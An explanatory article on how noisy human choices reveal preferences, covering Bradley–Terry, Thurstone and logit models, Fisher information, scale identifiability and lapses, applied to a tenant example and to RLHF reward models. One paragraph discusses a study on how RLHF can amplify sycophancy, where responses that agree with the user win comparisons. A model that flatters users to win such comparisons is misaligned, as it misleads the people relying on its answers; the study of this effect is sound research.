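# How the difficulty of a human choice changes what it reveals about their preferences

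## How a noisy choice becomes evidence about preferences

Economists, psychologists and AI developers learn much of what they know about people's preferences by watching people choose. They infer from a choice the *utility* of each option, a number for how much the person values it. (In reward learning, the branch of AI that infers goals from human behaviour, this number is called *reward*.) But people are not perfectly consistent, and someone offered the same two options on two different days will sometimes choose differently. Researchers therefore model a choice as noisy evidence of a preference, and what they can infer from it depends on what they assume about the noise.

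Suppose a tenant is choosing between two similar flats. The second adds 30 minutes of commuting a day and costs x euros less a month. At some saving, m, the tenant would choose each flat half the time. This *balance point* is the price the tenant puts on the extra commute. If we measure utility in euros of monthly rent, the *utility gap* Δ (the farther flat's utility minus the nearer one's) is x − m.

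Suppose first that the tenant always takes the farther flat when x is above m and never when it is below. If the tenant accepts 300 euros, m must be less than 300, but it could be 290 or 20, because the tenant would accept in either case. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats each choice by a perfectly rational person as a constraint that the chosen option has at least as much utility as the rejected one. A questioner could still narrow down m by raising and lowering the offer, but repeating an offer would add no information. A single slip can also leave no value of m that fits all the answers, as happens if the tenant declines 300 euros on Monday and accepts 250 on Tuesday.

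The *noisy-rational model* drops the assumption of perfect consistency. Better options are more likely to win, but they do not always win:

P(choose the farther flat) = σ(β(x − m)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The *rationality parameter* β sets how sharply the probability responds to the utility gap, so a low β means noisy choices. Suppose m is 200 euros and β is 0.02 per euro. The tenant then takes the farther flat 50% of the time at x = 200, 88% at x = 300, and 98% at x = 400. The offer of 200 euros gives a *near-indifferent choice*, which is a choice between options of almost equal utility. The offer of 400 euros gives a *confident choice*, which the tenant would make the same way almost every time.

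In this model, how often the tenant accepts an offer shows how far the offer is from the balance point. The *log odds* of a choice, the logarithm of the ratio of the two options' probabilities, equal βΔ. An observer who knows that β is 0.02 and sees the tenant accept 300 euros 88% of the time can calculate log odds of about 2, divide by 0.02, and conclude that the offer is about 100 euros above the balance point. The observer couldn't calculate this distance for a perfectly consistent tenant, who would accept every offer above the balance point.

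### From answers to an estimate

An analyst observes only a handful of answers, not the probabilities behind them, and usually connects the two through the *likelihood*. For yes-or-no data, Treutwein and Strasburger's *Fitting the psychometric function* defines the likelihood as the product, over all trials, of the probability under the model of the answer the person gave. The analyst computes this product for different values of the unknowns and prefers the values that make it large.

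Suppose the tenant declines 100 euros, accepts 200 and accepts 300, and we know that β is 0.02. If m were 150, these answers would have probabilities of 0.73, 0.73 and 0.95, which multiply to 0.51. The product is 0.39 for m = 200 and 0.19 for m = 250, and it is highest when m is about 145. A value of 250 is still possible, but if we had assumed a perfectly consistent tenant, the yes to 200 would have ruled it out.

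A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the given kind would recover it, because no other value would produce the same data. Suppose the landlord only ever offers 300 euros, and the tenant accepts 88% of the time. Both a balance point of 200 with β = 0.02 and a balance point of 250 with β = 0.04 predict this rate. Offers at several prices would distinguish them, since the second curve is steeper. But we can't learn how much the tenant likes the two flats overall from any set of offers, because adding the same amount to the utility of each leaves every probability unchanged.

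*Fisher information* measures how precisely, on average, one observation determines an identifiable quantity. It is large when a small change in m would noticeably change the probabilities of the answers, relative to the ordinary scatter in those answers. Formally, it is the average squared slope of the log-likelihood. Information from independent answers adds up, and the variance of any unbiased estimate is at least the inverse of the total. Collecting four times as many answers of the same kind therefore halves the lower bound on the standard error. In the noisy-rational model, an offer near m provides more information about m than an offer with an obvious answer.

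### What the noise was supposed to be

The S-shaped curve began in psychophysics, the study of how sensation depends on physical stimuli. In work published in 1860, Gustav Fechner had people lift pairs of weights and judge which was heavier. Link, in *Rediscovering the Past* (1994), credits him with the first theory of mental judgment to apply the mathematics of Gaussian error, the bell curve, to human discrimination. Later psychophysicists describe such data by a threshold (the curve's position) and a slope, the counterparts of m and β. The noise was in perception. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Fechner, Gustav Theodor*, Fechner seems to have resisted calling it error and saw the fluctuations as a person's free way of reacting to a stimulus.

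In 1927, Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, extended the study of noisy judgments from questions with a right answer, such as which of two weights is heavier, to questions without one, such as which of two flats is better. He explained in *Three Psychophysical Laws* that his theory uses the proportion of judgments that are similar, not the proportion that are correct, so it needs no physical scale to check the answers against. It could therefore apply to the excellence of handwriting or to opinions on public issues.

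Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, supposed that each option sets off some reaction in the person, which he called a discriminal process, noncommittally, so as not to have to decide whether it was psychical or chemical. The reaction to the same option fluctuates from one occasion to the next. On any given occasion the person prefers whichever option happens to produce the higher reaction. If the two reactions have average values S₁ and S₂, standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation r, then

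S₁ − S₂ = z √(s₁² + s₂² − 2r s₁s₂),

where z is the point on the standard normal curve that matches the proportion of people, or of occasions, favouring the first option. Thurstone's simplest version, Case V, assumes no correlation and gives every option the same standard deviation. For the tenant it becomes

P(choose the farther flat) = Φ((x − m)/s),

with Φ the cumulative normal curve and s the standard deviation of the difference between the two reactions. Setting s to 85 euros gives 50%, 88% and 99% at the three offers, almost the logistic figures. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, report that the logistic and normal versions usually fit data about equally well. They part company in the tails. At an offer of 600 euros the logistic tenant refuses about once in 3,000 times, the normal tenant about once in 800,000.

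Thurstone's law originally described one person judging the same pair many times. Few people are willing to do that, and he extended the law to groups in which each member judges each pair once. He thought this was safe as long as the group was not "split in some curious way". This condition is more demanding than it sounds, because a divided group and a wavering individual can choose each option in the same proportions.

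The logistic version originated separately with Ernst Zermelo, who developed it in the 1920s to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. The *Bradley–Terry model* gives each option a positive strength π and makes the probability of choosing i over j equal to πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). If β times utility is the logarithm of strength, this probability is again σ(βΔ). Odds multiply along a chain, so if people choose flat A over flat B at 3 to 1, and B over C at 2 to 1, the model implies that they choose A over C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the same formula from the axiom that the relative odds of choosing two options do not depend on what else is on the menu. Luce's axiom restricts the probabilities but does not specify what produces them. Hamilton and colleagues show that Thurstone's model can also produce them if the fluctuations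 follow a Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of many small influences, whereas the normal distribution describes their average.

Psychologists such as Thurstone and Luce saw choice as intrinsically probabilistic, but the economist Daniel McFadden treated it as deterministic and attributed the apparent randomness to what the analyst can't observe, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000). In his model, the utility a person gets from each option is the sum of a part that depends on things the analyst can observe, such as cost and travel time, and a part that depends on things the analyst can't. The person picks the option with the highest total. If the unobserved parts follow independent Gumbel distributions, the share of people who choose each option takes the logistic form, and β is inversely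 proportional to the standard deviation of the unobserved parts.

On this account, 88% at 300 euros can describe a hundred tenants who look alike on paper, rather than one tenant who wavers. Of these, 88 have balance points below 300 and would say yes every time. The other 12 have higher balance points, perhaps because they hate trains, so they aren't making a mistake when they say no.

McFadden's test case was commuting. Before the Bay Area Rapid Transit system opened around San Francisco, his team surveyed travellers, fitted a model of their choices and forecast that the new trains would carry 6.3% of trips to work. McFadden (2002) recalls in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* that the official forecast was about 15% and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. He adds that the team was partly right for the wrong reasons, because it had overestimated how willing people were to walk to public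 transport. The result is good evidence that such models can predict aggregate shares, but weaker evidence that the utilities in them are correct, since errors in the utilities can offset one another in the total.

### The Boltzmann-rational human

Reward-learning researchers adopted the formula and called it *Boltzmann-rational*, after a distribution in statistical physics. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(β × reward), which reduces to σ(βΔ) when there are two options. The noise now represents limited effort or ability. Jeon and colleagues justify the formula with Herbert Simon's idea of *satisficing*, which means settling for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. They suppose that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by an average of ε. Many probability distributions over the options meet that condition, and they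 select the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the most spread-out, because it adds no further assumptions about the person. The result is the Boltzmann formula, in which β falls as ε grows, from infinity for a person with no shortfall to zero for one who picks at random.

With only two options, the average loss already determines the error rate, without any need to maximize entropy. At 300 euros a wrong choice costs the tenant 100 euros, so an average loss of 12 euros means that the tenant errs 12% of the time. The maximum-entropy argument also doesn't show that β stays the same from one offer to the next. A tenant who tolerated an average loss of 10 euros on every offer would err 10% of the time at 300 euros and 5% of the time at 400 euros, which correspond to β values of 0.022 and 0.015. Statisticians have another maximum-entropy derivation that does put all pairs on one scale, by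 requiring the expected number of wins for each option to match the observed number. But the analyst imposes that condition on the data, and it is unrelated to how hard anyone was thinking.

Whatever its justification, the formula is now widely used in AI. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard procedure for language models. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. In one example, the prompt is a question about who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma; the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source, and the person prefers the second. Developers then take a pretrained language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust it to maximise the Bradley–Terry likelihood of the recorded picks. The result is a *reward model*, which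 scores new responses, and developers use its scores to train the language model itself. The formula they fit usually has no β in it, so the unit of reward absorbs the noise. Liu and colleagues point out that only differences in reward are identifiable, as with the two flats.

The commonly used versions of these models all assume that a choice is difficult only because the options are close in utility. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) discusses the general form of this assumption, called Simple Scalability. Each option has a place on a single utility scale, and the probability of choosing one over another depends only on their two places. The noisy-rational model is stricter, because the probability depends only on the distance between them and β is the same for every pair. Thurstone's full law was less restrictive and let an ambiguous option have a wider spread of reactions than a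 clear one, but Case V made the spreads equal.

The step from 88% to 100 euros depends on the assumption. Suppose the farther flat also differs from the nearer one in size, light and neighbours, and the tenant struggles to weigh these differences. The tenant might then choose the farther flat only 60% of the time, even though it is better by 200 euros a month. With β still at 0.02, the formula would give a gap of only 20 euros a month.

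## How much one choice tells at each level of difficulty

The Fisher information of a choice follows from the noisy-rational model in a few lines. Let Y be 1 if the tenant takes the farther flat and 0 if not, and let p = σ(βΔ) be the probability of a yes. The log-likelihood of the answer is

Y log p + (1 − Y) log(1 − p).

When Δ rises slightly, p rises at the rate βp(1 − p), and the slope of the log-likelihood works out to β(Y − p). The term Y − p is the difference between the tenant's answer and the model's prediction. It averages zero, and its average square is p(1 − p), so

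I(Δ) = β²p(1 − p).

Because Δ is x − m and the analyst knows x, one answer gives the same information about the balance point m.

The least predictable answers are the most informative. These come at an even split, where the S-shaped curve is steepest. Answers also scatter most there, which alone would make them worse evidence, but information is the square of the steepness divided by the scatter, so the steepness matters more. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) likens an obvious comparison to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is.

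With β at 0.02 and m at 200 euros, the tenant's answers are worth the following:

| Offer (euros) | Log odds | Chance of a yes | p(1 − p) | Standard error of m from 100 answers (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 10 |
| 250 | 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 11 |
| 300 | 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 15 |
| 350 | 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 24 |
| 400 | 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 38 |

Offers near the balance point are also informative. At 250 euros, the tenant says yes almost three times out of four, and an answer still gives about 80% of the maximum information. The information falls steeply at higher offers, and 14 answers at 400 euros give about as much as one at 200.

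One answer provides at most β²/4 of information, because p(1 − p) is never more than a quarter. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) derives this ceiling for comparisons of this kind. For this tenant, 100 answers can't give a standard error below 10 euros, whatever prices are offered. A tenant with half the β would have to answer 400 times for the same precision. These figures assume that the analyst knows β.

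### When nearly every answer agrees

The standard error of 38 euros at the 400-euro offer is only a rough guide. The tenant refuses that offer about two times in 100, so the estimate depends on a couple of answers. The estimate of m would be 170 euros after one refusal, 205 after two and 226 after three. There is also a 16% chance that the tenant never refuses, in which case the likelihood keeps rising as m falls and the best-fitting value is minus infinity.

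When an analyst converts a choice probability back into a utility gap, a small change in the probability has a much larger effect near 0 or 1. Revising an acceptance rate from 50% to 51% raises the estimated gap by 2 euros, while revising it from 98% to 99% raises it by 35 euros. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, show that the same thing happens when a neural network estimates the rewards. Their bound on the error in a reward difference has p(1 − p) in the denominator, where p is the choice probability, so the bound grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1. They conclude that people should compare responses that are fairly close in reward.

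For wide gaps, p(1 − p) shrinks roughly exponentially as the gap grows. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces a known weakness of online reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to this fact. In online RLHF, people keep comparing new responses while the language model is training. For earlier algorithms, the number of comparisons that guarantees a good result grows exponentially with the range of rewards. Some of those algorithms compare each new response with one from the original, weaker model. The new response then wins nearly every time, even if it is far from the best available, so people's choices give little guidance on how to improve it.

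Infinite estimates can arise with any number of options. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) describe the simplest case in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. If an option wins every comparison it is in, its estimated utility has no upper limit. They also cite Ford's 1957 proof that the estimates are finite and unique only if, however we divide the options into two groups, some option in each group has beaten an option in the other.

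A single comparison can cause the problem. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example in which one option has a true reward of 1 and two others have a reward of 0. People compare the best option with one rival 1,000 times and with the other only once. The estimated reward gap for the first pair is about right. The estimated gap for the second pair is infinite whichever option wins, and the worse option has a 27% chance of winning. If it does, the analyst would rank it above all the rest because of one answer, and a language model trained on these rewards would learn to produce it.

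Analysts usually prevent this by penalising large utilities or by starting from a prior distribution that makes them unlikely. Xing, for example, adds half a vote to each side of every comparison. If the tenant accepted 400 euros 100 times out of 100, this correction would put m at about 135 euros. Adding a tenth of a vote would put it at about 55. The estimate depends largely on the correction because the tenant's answers are compatible with any sufficiently low m.

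Lopsided comparisons can also dominate an average. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case in which people usually prefer responses that agree with the user, but those responses have a lower average estimated reward than the alternatives. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses beat a standard alternative 60% of the time, and the rest beat it 2% of the time. Agreeing responses then win 54% of comparisons, but their average log odds of winning are slightly below zero, because the log odds are 0.41 for the common kind and −3.89 for the rare kind. The rare kind makes the average negative, and its score would also be the least accurate if estimated from a modest number of comparisons.

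### Size against direction

A near-indifferent choice is good evidence about the size of a utility gap but poor evidence about which option is better. At 210 euros, the log odds are 0.2 and the tenant says yes 55% of the time. An analyst who takes a majority vote of the tenant's answers would need about 270 answers to reduce the chance of picking the wrong flat to 5%. The analyst would need only 11 answers at 250 euros and three at 300 euros. At 400 euros, a single answer is wrong less than 2% of the time.

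A cleverer analysis of the answers at 210 euros wouldn't help, because if the question is whether the gap is plus or minus 10 euros, the likelihood depends only on how many times the tenant said yes and no. Xing proves a lower bound on the number of answers that any method of deciding needs. In this case the bound is about 81 answers, which is below the true requirement, but it shows how the requirement grows. For small gaps, halving the gap quadruples the number of answers needed.

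The 270 answers give an estimate of m with a standard error of about 6 euros, but m is only 10 euros below the offer, so even this precision is barely enough to show which side of the offer it is on. When the offer is 400 euros, m is 200 euros below it, and very crude evidence can show that it is lower. A yes to 400 euros has a probability of 0.12 if m is 500, 0.98 if m is 200 and more than 0.99 if m is 100, so it is strong evidence against 500 but hardly distinguishes 200 from 100. A yes from a perfectly consistent tenant would be similar, because it would only set an upper limit on m.

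Xing measures the contrast in data from an experiment on perception, where the right answer is known. In 31,854 trials, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. On average, one answer provided 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer and 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. (The result of a fair coin toss provides one bit.) The second number is so small partly because each bar was equally likely to be the closer one, so people chose each about half the time whether the difference was large or small. To learn the size of a difference from choices, an analyst has to see how often people give the same answer to a repeated comparison, or combine answers to related comparisons.

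How much the sizes of the gaps between utilities matter depends on what the analyst will do with the utilities. Sun and colleagues point out that a reward model used only to pick the best of several responses just has to rank them correctly. Wide gaps help with this because people label more of the pairs correctly. Sun and colleagues calculate that people will label 67% of randomly drawn pairs correctly if β times the standard deviation of the rewards is 1, and 84% if it is about 3.2. They therefore recommend comparing responses to different prompts, which tend to be further apart in reward than responses to the same prompt. Their advice to compare responses that are close in reward is for recovering the rewards themselves.

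Knowing the order of someone's preferences is often not enough. In the standard training objective that Liu and colleagues describe, developers maximise the reward minus a penalty for departing from the original language model, so the size of a reward difference determines how large a departure it can justify. Similarly, knowing that the tenant prefers the farther flat at 400 euros off doesn't tell the landlord how much smaller a discount the tenant would accept.

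### Options that differ in several ways

In the tenant's choice so far, only one quantity was unknown. Usually options differ in several features, and the analyst wants to estimate how much weight the person gives to each. Let z be the list of differences between the two options, one for each feature, and w the list of weights. If we measure utility in units of log odds, β becomes part of the weights, and p = σ(w·z), where w·z multiplies each weight by the corresponding difference and adds up the results. Liu and colleagues and Shen and colleagues both give the Fisher information about the weights as

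I(w) = p(1 − p)zz′,

where zz′ is the matrix of products of every pair of entries in z. If the analyst is unsure of only one weight, the formula reduces to p(1 − p) times the square of the difference in that feature.

A comparison can therefore be uninformative even when the person is evenly split. Our tenant values 30 minutes a day at 200 euros a month, or 6.67 euros for each daily minute. If one flat is 20 euros cheaper but adds three minutes, the choice is also an exact tie, but each difference is a tenth as large, so each answer gives a hundredth of the information. After 100 answers, the standard error of the estimated price of a minute is 0.33 euros for the larger trade and 3.3 euros, half of the price itself, for the smaller one. If the two flats were identical, z would be zero and no number of answers would reveal anything about the weights.

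A near-tie between very different flats, on the other hand, reveals a trade-off. The tenant gives up something substantial either way, and an even split shows that the tenant values one flat's advantages about as much as the other's. But it reveals only that trade-off. If both flats get the same amount of sun, the choice is no evidence of how much the tenant values sunlight.

To learn how the tenant values sunlight, the landlord might offer two flats that differ in nothing else. Suppose that each extra hour of sun a day adds 0.4 to the log odds of the tenant picking the sunnier flat. If the flats differ by one hour, the choice is fairly close, but little sunlight is at stake. If they differ by six hours, the tenant picks the sunnier flat 92% of the time, yet the choice gives about 11 times as much information about the value of an hour. Six hours is the best difference to use with sunlight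 alone, because a larger one makes the choice too predictable. But if the landlord already knows how the tenant values money, adding 120 euros to the rent of the sunnier flat would make the tenant equally likely to pick either one, while keeping the six-hour difference. Each choice would then give more than three times as much information as it did when the rents were equal.

Shen and colleagues tested whether both parts of the formula matter in practice by comparing eight ways of selecting pairs of responses for labelling, using three language models and two datasets. Selecting pairs by the full formula gave better reward models than selecting them by any one of closest rewards, widest reward gap, or largest difference in features. The labels came from an existing reward model, so the test did not capture other things that make a comparison hard for people.

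Shared features also explain how reward models can work with so little data on each response. Sun and colleagues note that people typically compare a given response with another only once. If every response had its own utility, each comparison would imply an infinite gap between two utilities, as in Zhu and colleagues' example. A reward model instead estimates one set of weights for all responses, so each comparison also affects its predictions for other pairs.

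### Strong preferences as evidence about other pairs

In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of choosing A over C equal the odds of choosing A over B times the odds of choosing B over C. Answers about one pair are therefore also evidence about another pair that shares an option with it, but that evidence is unreliable if the shared option loses almost every time.

Suppose that A and B are pleasant flats and C is a damp basement. People choose A over C 99% of the time, and C over B 2% of the time. The odds are 99 to 1 and 1 to 49, which multiply to about 2 to 1, so the model implies that people will choose A over B 67% of the time. If one more person in a sample of 100 chose the basement over A, lowering A's share to 98%, the model would imply 50% instead.

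Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, calculate how sensitive such predictions are. In the Bradley–Terry model, when the probability of choosing A over C changes slightly, the implied probability of choosing A over B changes by a multiple of that amount. The multiple is p(1 − p) for A against B divided by p(1 − p) for A against C, which is about 22 here. It would be about 1 if people chose A over C 60% of the time and C over B 40% of the time. Thurstone's normal curve has the same problem as the logistic curve. They prove that the multiple can become arbitrarily large for any smooth, symmetric curve that rises from 0 to 1 and depends only on the utility gap.

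They also looked for this sensitivity in a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained it on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds, fitting the model directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model. In each dataset, the first animal beat the second 99% of the time. The researchers varied how often the second beat the third, and included no comparisons of the first with the third. Small changes in the data sometimes shifted the trained model's preferences from near 0 to near 1. But some of the large shifts occurred where the theory did not predict them. Xu and Kankanhalli suspect that the model's existing biases and difficulties in training caused this.

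Xu and Kankanhalli conclude that a reward model that reproduces strong preferences faithfully will make fragile predictions about pairs that nobody has compared, while one that tones them down will be more stable but will understate how strongly people feel. Where possible, asking people about the missing pair is far more efficient than inferring their preference from other comparisons. By the formula for Fisher information, 100 direct choices between A and B would determine their utility gap about as precisely as 3,400 choices between A and the basement and another 3,400 between B and the basement.

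## Telling the strength of a preference from the noise in choosing

The calculations so far took β as known, but an analyst usually has to estimate it from the same choices that are supposed to reveal the utility gap. The probability of a choice depends only on the product βΔ, so a strong preference expressed noisily looks just like a weak one expressed cleanly. Xing shows that if both factors are unknown, no number of repeated answers to a single comparison can separate them.

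At 400 euros, for example, the tenant accepts 98% of the time. A landlord who makes only that offer learns that β(400 − m) = 4. This is true if m is 200 and β is 0.02, but also if m is 0 and β is 0.01, which would mean the tenant doesn't mind the longer commute.

If the landlord only ever offers 200 euros and the tenant accepts half the time, then β(200 − m) = 0. Unless the tenant is choosing at random, m must be 200, but β could be anything. The landlord therefore couldn't predict how often the tenant would accept 250 euros, which would be 73% of the time if β is 0.02 and 99% if β is 0.1. The acceptance rates for the two offers together determine both m and β.

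β can differ greatly between people. In the experiment with tilted bars, where the experimenters set the true difference, Xing finds that the slopes of 25 people's curves ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 per step of difference. Faced with a one-step difference, the least sensitive person would choose correctly about 61% of the time and the most sensitive about 94%. An analyst who saw only the choices, and assumed the same β for everyone, would conclude that the difference was six times as large for the second person. With bars, a protractor can settle the matter, but there is no such instrument for preferences.

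### Where to measure each unknown

Psychophysicists have the same problem when they estimate the threshold and slope of a psychometric function, the curve that relates a person's answers to the strength of a stimulus. Some stimuli are good for estimating the threshold and others for estimating the slope.

For the tenant's balance point, the best offer is the one that produces an even split. The information about β, if we know m, follows in the same way as the information about m. A small change in β changes the log odds at a rate of x − m, so one answer gives

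I(β) = (x − m)²p(1 − p).

The information about β, I(β), is zero at an even split, because changing β tilts the curve around its midpoint without moving it. I(β) is also small far from the midpoint, because the answers there are predictable. To find the best offers for measuring β, let z be the log odds, β(x − m). Then I(β) is proportional to z²p(1 − p), which is largest when z tanh(z/2) = 2. The solutions are z = ±2.4, which correspond to offers of 80 and 320 euros. The tenant says yes to these about 8% and 92% of the time, respectively.

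To estimate both unknowns together, we can choose the offers that minimise the area of their joint confidence region. This means maximising the determinant of the information matrix, which is zero if all the answers are at one offer. If we split the answers equally between two offers at the same distance above and below m, the determinant is proportional to the square of zp(1 − p). It is largest when z tanh(z/2) = 1, which gives z = ±1.54. These values correspond to offers of about 123 euros, which the tenant accepts about 18% of the time, and about 277 euros, which the tenant accepts about 82% of the time.

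With 100 answers, split equally where there are two offers, the standard errors are approximately:

| Offers (euros) | Chance of a yes | Standard error of m (euros) | Standard error of β (% of β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 only | 50% | 10 | No estimate |
| 150 and 250 | 27% and 73% | 11 | 23 |
| 123 and 277 | 18% and 82% | 13 | 17 |
| 80 and 320 | 8% and 92% | 18 | 15 |
| 0 and 400 | 2% and 98% | 38 | 19 |

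Compared with asking only at 200 euros, somewhat easier questions cost little precision in m and give a usable estimate of β.

### Sweet points and lapses of attention

The best offers depend on m and β, which the questioner doesn't know in advance. An adaptive procedure therefore chooses each question based on the previous answers. Shen and Richards (2012), in *A maximum-likelihood procedure for estimating psychometric functions*, describe one for hearing tests. The experimenter starts with a set of candidate curves and a prior probability for each. After every answer, a computer multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance of that answer if the candidate were correct, and finds the most probable curve. It then sets the next tone at one of that curve's *sweet points*, the levels at which an answer is expected to most reduce the uncertainty about one of the unknowns.

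Sweet points depend on the task. In many hearing tests, the listener has to say which of two intervals contained a tone, and someone who hears nothing is right half the time by guessing. The curve therefore runs from 50% to 100%, and a formula that Shen and Richards quote gives a sweet point for the threshold of about 81% correct. For a task without such guessing, the same formula gives 50%, as in the tenant example.

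People also make mistakes that have nothing to do with the difficulty of the question. A listener whose attention wanders can miss a loud tone. Psychophysicists call these mistakes *lapses* and model them with a curve that levels off before it reaches 100%. Suppose that the tenant doesn't read 4% of offers and answers those at random. The chance of a yes becomes

0.02 + 0.96σ(β(x − m)).

Lapses lower the acceptance rate at 277 euros only from 82% to 81%, but at 600 euros they make the tenant refuse about once in 49 times instead of once in 3,000. An analyst who knew that β was 0.02 but ignored lapses would estimate m at 204 euros from many answers at 277 euros, and at 406 euros from many answers at 600. If the analyst also didn't know β and used answers at 200 and 600 euros, the estimate of m would be right, but the estimate of β would be 0.0097, less than half its true value. Confident choices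 are therefore risky evidence about noise, because a few careless answers can largely determine the estimate.

The usual remedy is to estimate the lapse rate too. In *Adaptive maximum-likelihood estimation of psychometric slope*, Lisi recommends including some very strong stimuli, because stimuli further from the threshold give better estimates of the lapse rate. Lisi also finds that the best stimuli for measuring the slope are closer to the threshold when lapses are more common. With few answers, however, an unconstrained lapse rate can produce absurd estimates, so Treutwein and Strasburger suggest a prior that favours rates of up to 5%.

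Shen and Richards compared procedures on simulated listeners who lapsed, giving each 200 trials. All the procedures estimated the threshold about equally well. But when a procedure tested only at the threshold's sweet point, its estimates of the lapse rate reflected little except the prior, as did its slope estimates for a listener with a shallow curve. The procedures that also tested at the other sweet points estimated both the lapse rate and the slope reasonably well.

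A person with a low β makes mistakes on easy questions even without lapsing, so *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* counts as lapses only the errors that remain however strong the stimulus is. The landlord could check by raising the offer further. If the tenant's refusals keep becoming rarer, they come from ordinary noise, and if they level off at 2%, they come from lapses. The distinction matters when comparing people. *Psychophysics with children* reports that participants who made more mistakes on very easy trials generally had higher thresholds for telling speeds apart. Part of this relationship was an artefact of estimation, because lapses raised the thresholds more under some methods than under others.

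### What econometricians hold fixed

Econometricians call β the *scale* of a choice model, and they usually fix it by setting the standard deviation of the unobserved part of utility to a constant. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, point out that setting the scale to 1 means the model estimates only the product of scale and taste. If the estimated weights in one dataset are half as large as in another, the people in the first may care half as much about everything, or their choices may be twice as noisy.

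We could estimate the tenant's β only because we measured utility in euros, which fixes the value of a euro at one unit. Suppose a second tenant has the same balance point but a β of 0.01 per euro. This tenant may be more careless, or may care half as much about both money and time. We can't tell which from any set of offers that vary the rent and the commute.

The balance point, though, is the same either way. If the log odds are 0.02 for each euro saved minus 0.133 for each extra daily minute, the tenant's *willingness to pay* to avoid a minute is 0.133/0.02, or 6.67 euros a month. Doubling the noise halves both weights and leaves their ratio unchanged. Economists therefore often report such ratios instead of the weights, or estimate the ratios directly, which they call working in *willingness-to-pay space*. The formula β(x − m) already has this form. Hess and Rose caution that the multiplier,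 here β, isn't purely a measure of noise, because it also includes the person's sensitivity to cost.

Reward-learning researchers face this problem when they combine answers from many people. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) estimate a separate β for each crowdworker. An ideal annotator has a β of 1, someone who clicks at random has a β of 0, and someone who deliberately gives wrong answers has a β of −1. Multiplying all rewards by some number and dividing every β by it would leave the likelihood unchanged, so the researchers fix the spread of the rewards. Because the workers judge a common set of items, the method can then estimate how reliable they are relative to one another. But it assumes that all workers have the same rewards, so on a matter of taste, an honest worker with the opposite preferences would also get a β of −1.

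### When some people choose more noisily than others

Two groups can differ in their preferences, their scale or both. Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere set out a test for this in 1993. The analyst fits a separate model to each group, then a joint model in which the groups have the same preferences but different scales. If the joint model fits almost as well, the analyst concludes that the groups differ only in how noisily they choose.

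In *Discrete choice models*, Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016) show that noisy choices can hide a difference in preferences. They simulated two groups of 5,000 people choosing among options with four attributes. Group A valued all four, while group B placed no value on the first two and made noisier choices. A test for different preferences between the groups found no sign of any (p = 0.9995), because group B's choices were too noisy to distinguish a small weight from zero.

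An analyst can set either group's scale to 1 in the joint model, and the two versions fit the data equally well and make the same predictions. With group A as the baseline, the weight on the first attribute is 0.12 and statistically significant, so the analyst might report that everyone values all four attributes and that group B is just less consistent. With group B as the baseline, the weight is 0.04 and no longer significant, so the analyst might report that the first two attributes don't matter.

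Davis and colleagues found the same effect in a survey of 52 members of fishing organisations in Chile, who picked the most and least important reasons not to monitor their fishing grounds. The model placed a quarter of them in a more consistent group and the rest in a less consistent one, and let the noise differ between "most important" and "least important" answers. Three of the six estimated weights were significant when the baseline was the more consistent group's "most important" answers, but none were when it was the less consistent group's "least important" answers.

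The change comes from uncertainty about the scale factor. The analyst converts one group's weights into the other's by multiplying them by an estimated ratio of scales, so an imprecise estimate makes the converted weights imprecise too. Davis and colleagues recommend reporting the converted weights for every group. In a related paper, *Interpretation issues in heteroscedastic conditional logit models*, Burton, Davis and Kragt recommend willingness to pay, which doesn't depend on the baseline. They also doubt that analysts should assume people whose choices are very noisy share everyone else's willingness to pay. The simulation shows why, because the joint model implies that both groups value the first attribute at about 0.28 times the third, when the true figure for group B is zero.

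Other models let scale vary from person to person. In *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (2007), Fiebig, Keane and colleagues set each person's weight on an attribute to the average weight multiplied by a personal scale, plus a personal deviation in taste. They fitted this model, and simpler versions of it, to ten surveys about choices such as medical tests, mobile phones and pizza delivery. On two criteria that penalise extra parameters, a model with varying scale beat the popular model in which only tastes vary, with a normal distribution, in all ten surveys. Variation in scale appeared to matter more for medical tests and phones than for pizza, holidays or charge cards, and they tentatively suggest that this is because the tests and phones are more complex.

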